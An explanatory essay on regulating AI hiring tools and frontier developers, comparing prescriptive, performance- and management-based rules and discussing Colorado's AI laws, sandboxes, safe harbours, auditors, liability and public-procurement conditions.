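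Most choices in designing a mandate involve a tradeoff. A rule that lets companies decide how to make a tool fair costs them less, because each can pick the cheapest method that works for its product. But almost any method may be defensible under such a rule, so inspectors struggle to show a breach. A precise rule is easier to check, but lawmakers have to choose the measure in advance and may choose the wrong one.

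Suppose an authority has 100 days a year for inspections. It can check one employer a day against a precise rule, or one every ten days against an open rule such as "use only fair tools". If 30% of employers break each rule, it finds 30 breaches of the precise rule or three of the open one. Suppose also that every breach of the open rule involves a tool that harms applicants. The authority then finds more harmful tools by enforcing the precise rule only if more than one in ten breaches of that rule involve such a tool.

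### Three kinds of rule for one hiring tool

A law can prescribe the steps a company takes, the results it must achieve, or the way it manages a risk internally. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) calls these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. The table applies them to a tool that ranks applicants for cashier jobs.

| Kind of rule | What the vendor must do | What an inspector checks |
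|---|---|---|
| Prescribed steps | Delete names, photos and postcodes before the tool scores a CV | Whether the software deletes them |
| Required results | Keep every group's impact ratio at 0.8 or above | The selection rates |
| Required management | Find out how the tool could treat people unfairly, set limits, monitor them and correct faults | The plan, the records and whether the vendor follows the plan |

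Prescribed steps suit an industry in which companies work in similar ways and technology changes slowly, because the regulator can then find one method that fits nearly everyone. Hiring tools vary too much for a single method. Some rank CVs and others score video interviews, and a rule that requires vendors to delete names would not stop a tool from marking applicants down for their accent. Vendors would also have little reason to look for a better method than the one in the law.

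Rules that require results suit harms that the regulator can measure easily, and they let the vendor choose its own method. An authority with the right data can easily calculate an impact ratio, but the harm that matters is rejecting people who would have done the job well, and nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. A tool that makes no mistakes can have a ratio of 0.4 and fail the test in the table, while one that picks people at random would normally pass, given enough applicants.

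Required management is most useful where companies differ widely and the regulator cannot measure the result well. A company knows its own product better than any official does, and this kind of law makes it use that knowledge. The AI Act's duties on risk and quality management are an example.

American food law has used such a rule since the 1990s. Meat and fish processors must list the hazards at each stage of production and identify the "critical control points" where they can remove or reduce those hazards. For each point, they must set a limit, monitor whether products stay within it, and plan what to do when one doesn't. A hiring vendor could treat the passing score as a control point. It might compare groups' selection rates every month and, if one group's rate falls below 70% of another's, stop using the score until it has found the cause.

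### What happened when food companies wrote their own plans

Many food companies wrote poor plans. Coglianese and Lazer cite in-depth government reviews of 47 American meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, which found significant violations at 44. At 42 of these, the company had not fully analysed its hazards. Most fish processors still lacked a compliant plan three years after the rules took effect.

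Inspectors had trouble judging the plans. They visited fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat inspectors were in the plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan.

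Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common in meat and poultry, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

Massachusetts required companies to write plans to use fewer toxic chemicals, but it did not require them to carry out the plans, and it kept the plans secret. Companies' use of the chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999. The state's toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average, but so did those of many other New England states, which had no comparable law.

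A company can also leave out of its plan the hazards that only it knows about, even though the law depends most on the company's knowledge for those hazards. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such approaches deserve more attention but are too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment.

Regulators can combine different kinds of rules. The US Department of Agriculture adds limits on Salmonella and E. coli to its planning rules. An AI authority could require vendors to manage the risk of bias, then test their tools with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. The test would expose some vendors who don't follow their plans, though vendors might tune their tools to pass it.

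### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has enacted two designs in two years. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required deployers to assess each system's impact. It never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, which starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

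Critics had called the first law heavy-handed and hard to implement, citing its broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. A bipartisan committee of legislators recommended the changes, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026). Even the original sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the first version "was pretty aggressive". All these complaints were predictions, because the law never applied and nobody could measure its burden or count the people it protected.

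The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It mostly gives people information and a chance to object. An employer that ranks applicants with software must tell them beforehand, which it can do with a prominent link. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain what part the software played and how to find out more, including the tool's name and developer. The applicant can then correct false information and ask for a human review. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and access to the original evidence, and may not default to the software's output.

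An inspector can check these duties more easily than "reasonable care", since an employer either sent the explanation or did not. But an explanation does not fix a biased tool. Human review could correct some decisions, yet employers must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an employer rejects 5,000 people and 10% of them ask for a half-hour review, the reviews will take 250 hours. The employer may call that unreasonable, and the statute sets no number for judging that claim.

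Colorado did avoid one weakness of New York City's law. A supermarket chain can escape the city's audit by giving a tool's score slightly less weight than the interview. Colorado's law covers the tool if its score affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, are narrower. According to IAPP, they cover a tool only if it makes the decision without a qualified human who analyses the output and can change the result. They also exempt many small companies, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size.

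Companies start preparing for a law before it applies, and Deng and colleagues want lawmakers to make use of this. The repeal of Colorado's first law may make that harder elsewhere, because companies that prepared early spent money on duties that never began and may wait longer next time.

### Warnings before penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that authorities begin with advice and persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, the authority moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally measures such as revoking its licence. Most cases should end at the bottom of this "pyramid", which saves the authority money and preserves the goodwill of companies that made honest mistakes. But the approach works only if companies believe that the authority will move up when they don't cooperate.

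Colorado has adopted part of this idea. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can correct a breach, the company gets 60 days to do so before the state sues. A company that would save 1 million euros a year by ignoring such a law could wait for the notice, which would take 50 years on average if the chance of getting caught were 2% a year. Colorado therefore lets the attorney general skip the notice if the state can show that a violation was knowing or repeated, but for a first violation the state must prove that the company acted knowingly.

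The top of Colorado's enforcement pyramid looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, which cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and more across the state. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week.

The attorney general's office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the office. The Chamber wants the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Failing that, it wants a grace period or staged deadlines. A binding delay would let businesses plan better but leave applicants without protection for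 longer.

Colorado will produce some evidence on whether warnings work. From January 2028, its attorney general must report each year how many companies received a chance to correct a violation and how many failed to.

### Sandboxes and safe harbours

In a regulatory sandbox, a company gets advice from the authority before its product goes on sale. A start-up could run its hiring tool on 10,000 old applications under the authority's supervision and learn whether its measure of bias is acceptable, and the authority would learn how such tools work. Sandboxes help with rules that are hard to implement, but officials have to spend a lot of time on a few companies that volunteer, and they may become reluctant to find fault with a product they helped to shape.

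Sandboxes have a longer history in finance. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering one, compared with firms that had not. This suggests a sandbox can ease the burden on young companies, but it does not show whether their customers were safer.

A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it does certain things. The EU offers a mild form by presuming that companies that follow its harmonised standards meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Colorado's 2024 law offered a stronger form, a defence for companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and followed a recognised framework such as NIST's.

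A safe harbour gives companies certainty. If vague rules leave even a careful company with a 0.5% yearly chance of a 15 million euro fine, a safe harbour that removes this risk saves it an expected 75,000 euros a year. But if a consultant's documents earn the same protection as doing the work they describe, companies have a reason to buy the documents and skip the work.

Lawmakers can avoid this by tying the protection to a result. California's rules normally require a business to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. An employer need not offer either if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer can rely on this exemption safely only if it has tested the tool. The employer also gives up some certainty, because a court may later find that it never qualified.

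Regulators can also leave the binding rule general and put the details into optional guidance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for food processors. A processor may use another method if it can show scientifically that the method is adequate. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as compulsory and so lose the flexibility it was meant to preserve.

### Auditors, registers and lists

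An authority with few inspectors can require companies to hire auditors. Cen and Alur call these external auditors, and reserve "third-party auditors" for those the company does not hire, such as a regulator's own staff or journalists. External auditors can specialise and cost the state little, but they have a reason to please the company that hires them. The authority then has to watch both the company, which may have broken the rules, and the auditor, who may have overlooked a violation.

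California enacted two laws regulating AI auditors in September 2026. One sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the registry must exist by January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. Connecticut and Virginia have similar frameworks, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

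Registration can keep out auditors with no qualifications, but it does not change who pays for the audit. Lawmakers could have the authority assign auditors and charge companies a fee, or make companies change auditors regularly. The EU's Digital Services Act bars large platforms from keeping the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. A new auditor is less attached to the client but also knows less about its systems.

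Public registers address null compliance. If New York City made every employer that uses hiring software register it, including employers that consider themselves exempt, researchers could see who had claimed an exemption and ask why. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository with a standard format and copies of old audits. They had to drop one report from their own study because it disappeared from a website before they had properly saved it. However, a register adds a small task for many harmless companies, and it would not protect anyone if the audits in it were worthless.

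Lists of covered uses can also be easier or harder to change. Colorado's legislature fixed the fields its law covers, but the attorney general can use examples and presumptions to clarify when a tool influences a decision enough for the law to apply. This lets officials respond to a new kind of tool without a new statute. But companies may get little time to adapt, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the required rules on explanations and human review, and the duties begin the same day. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by reviewing a list every two years and giving companies a year's notice of changes, but a new danger could then go unregulated for up to three years.

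### State laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The table draws on StateScoop's account, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Starts | Main duties | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
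| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | From 2028 |

These laws mostly require developers to manage risk internally. Under SB 53, a large developer must write its own safety framework and follow it, which is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Because the framework is published, outsiders can compare the developer's promises with its conduct. But the developer decides how ambitious the framework is, and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. A developer that loosened its commitments as Anthropic did in February 2026 could therefore still comply.

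Outside audits make it harder for a developer in Illinois to ignore its own framework. They add less if the framework is weak, because an auditor who checks only whether the developer keeps its promises will approve a developer that promised little.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An official can check that figure in minutes, and the threshold exempts start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a company with $400 million could develop a more dangerous model than one with $600 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for the same company.

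California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024, partly because it imposed strict standards based on a model's size, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 then lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. These concessions may have made the law possible, but they left California relying more on disclosure and less on holding developers liable for harm.

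### Making companies pay for harm

Lawmakers can let people sue companies after harm occurs instead of telling companies what to do. Liability is appealing because it targets the harm itself. A vendor should owe nothing if its tool hurts nobody, and a vendor with a dangerous tool can choose whichever precaution works best. Officials don't have to pick a measure of fairness in advance.

Liability works only if the people harmed find out, can prove their case and can afford to sue. Suppose a vendor could prevent 200 wrongful rejections by spending 80,000 euros on testing, and each rejection costs the applicant 1,000 euros. The total harm is 200,000 euros, so the vendor ought to test. But if only one applicant in ten wins compensation, the vendor expects to pay 20,000 euros and saves money by not testing. Testing saves the vendor money only if more than 40% of the applicants win. Courts could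 award larger damages or let applicants sue as a group, though a small vendor might go bankrupt before paying.

The law may also not recognise the harm. The EU's new product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself give a person a claim under them. Rejected applicants still have to rely on discrimination law. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2024 allowed an applicant to pursue discrimination claims against a hiring software vendor as an agent of the employers that used its software.

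Colorado's new law gives people no new right to sue for a breach of its own duties, but it should make it easier to sue under existing discrimination law. Rejected applicants learn that software played a part and can find out who made it. Courts must divide the fault between vendor and employer. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% at fault, the vendor's share is $70,000, which it cannot use a contract to pass on to the employer. The vendor is not liable if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended. Complying with the new law is no defence against a discrimination claim.

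California also combines the two approaches. A 2026 law on companion chatbots requires independent child safety audits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, to sue. WilmerHale found that the other AI and privacy bills from that session left enforcement to the authorities.

Liability alone also gives companies a reason not to test for bias, since the results could help someone sue. A mandate to test removes that choice, and liability gives companies a reason to correct what the tests find, which a testing mandate alone does not.

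### Conditions on public contracts

Governments can also refuse to buy AI systems that do not meet their conditions. StateScoop reports that California recently required AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks including bias and civil rights violations. A city that wants to buy a hiring tool could demand the results of a bias test, the right to run its own tests, and notice whenever the vendor changes the model. A vendor that refused would lose the sale immediately, and the city would not have to prove in court that the vendor had broken a law.

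Governments can impose similar conditions on their own staff. Canada's federal institutions have to complete an impact assessment before they deploy an automated decision system. As Cen and Alur describe it, the assessment was a questionnaire with 51 questions about risks and 34 about ways to reduce them.

Purchasing conditions are less coercive than a general mandate, because a vendor that finds them too expensive can sell elsewhere. They are also easier to revise, since the city can change them for the next contract. Private buyers may benefit too if the vendor makes one version of its tool for everyone. But a city's software buyers may know no more about bias than the inspectors who enforce a mandate, and they also want a low price and quick delivery.

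The main weakness of attaching conditions to public contracts is that they bind only vendors that want those contracts. If meeting the conditions costs a vendor 80,000 euros a year, it will comply for public contracts that bring in 200,000 euros of profit but not for ones that bring in 50,000. A vendor that gives up the public contracts can still sell the same untested tool to supermarkets.
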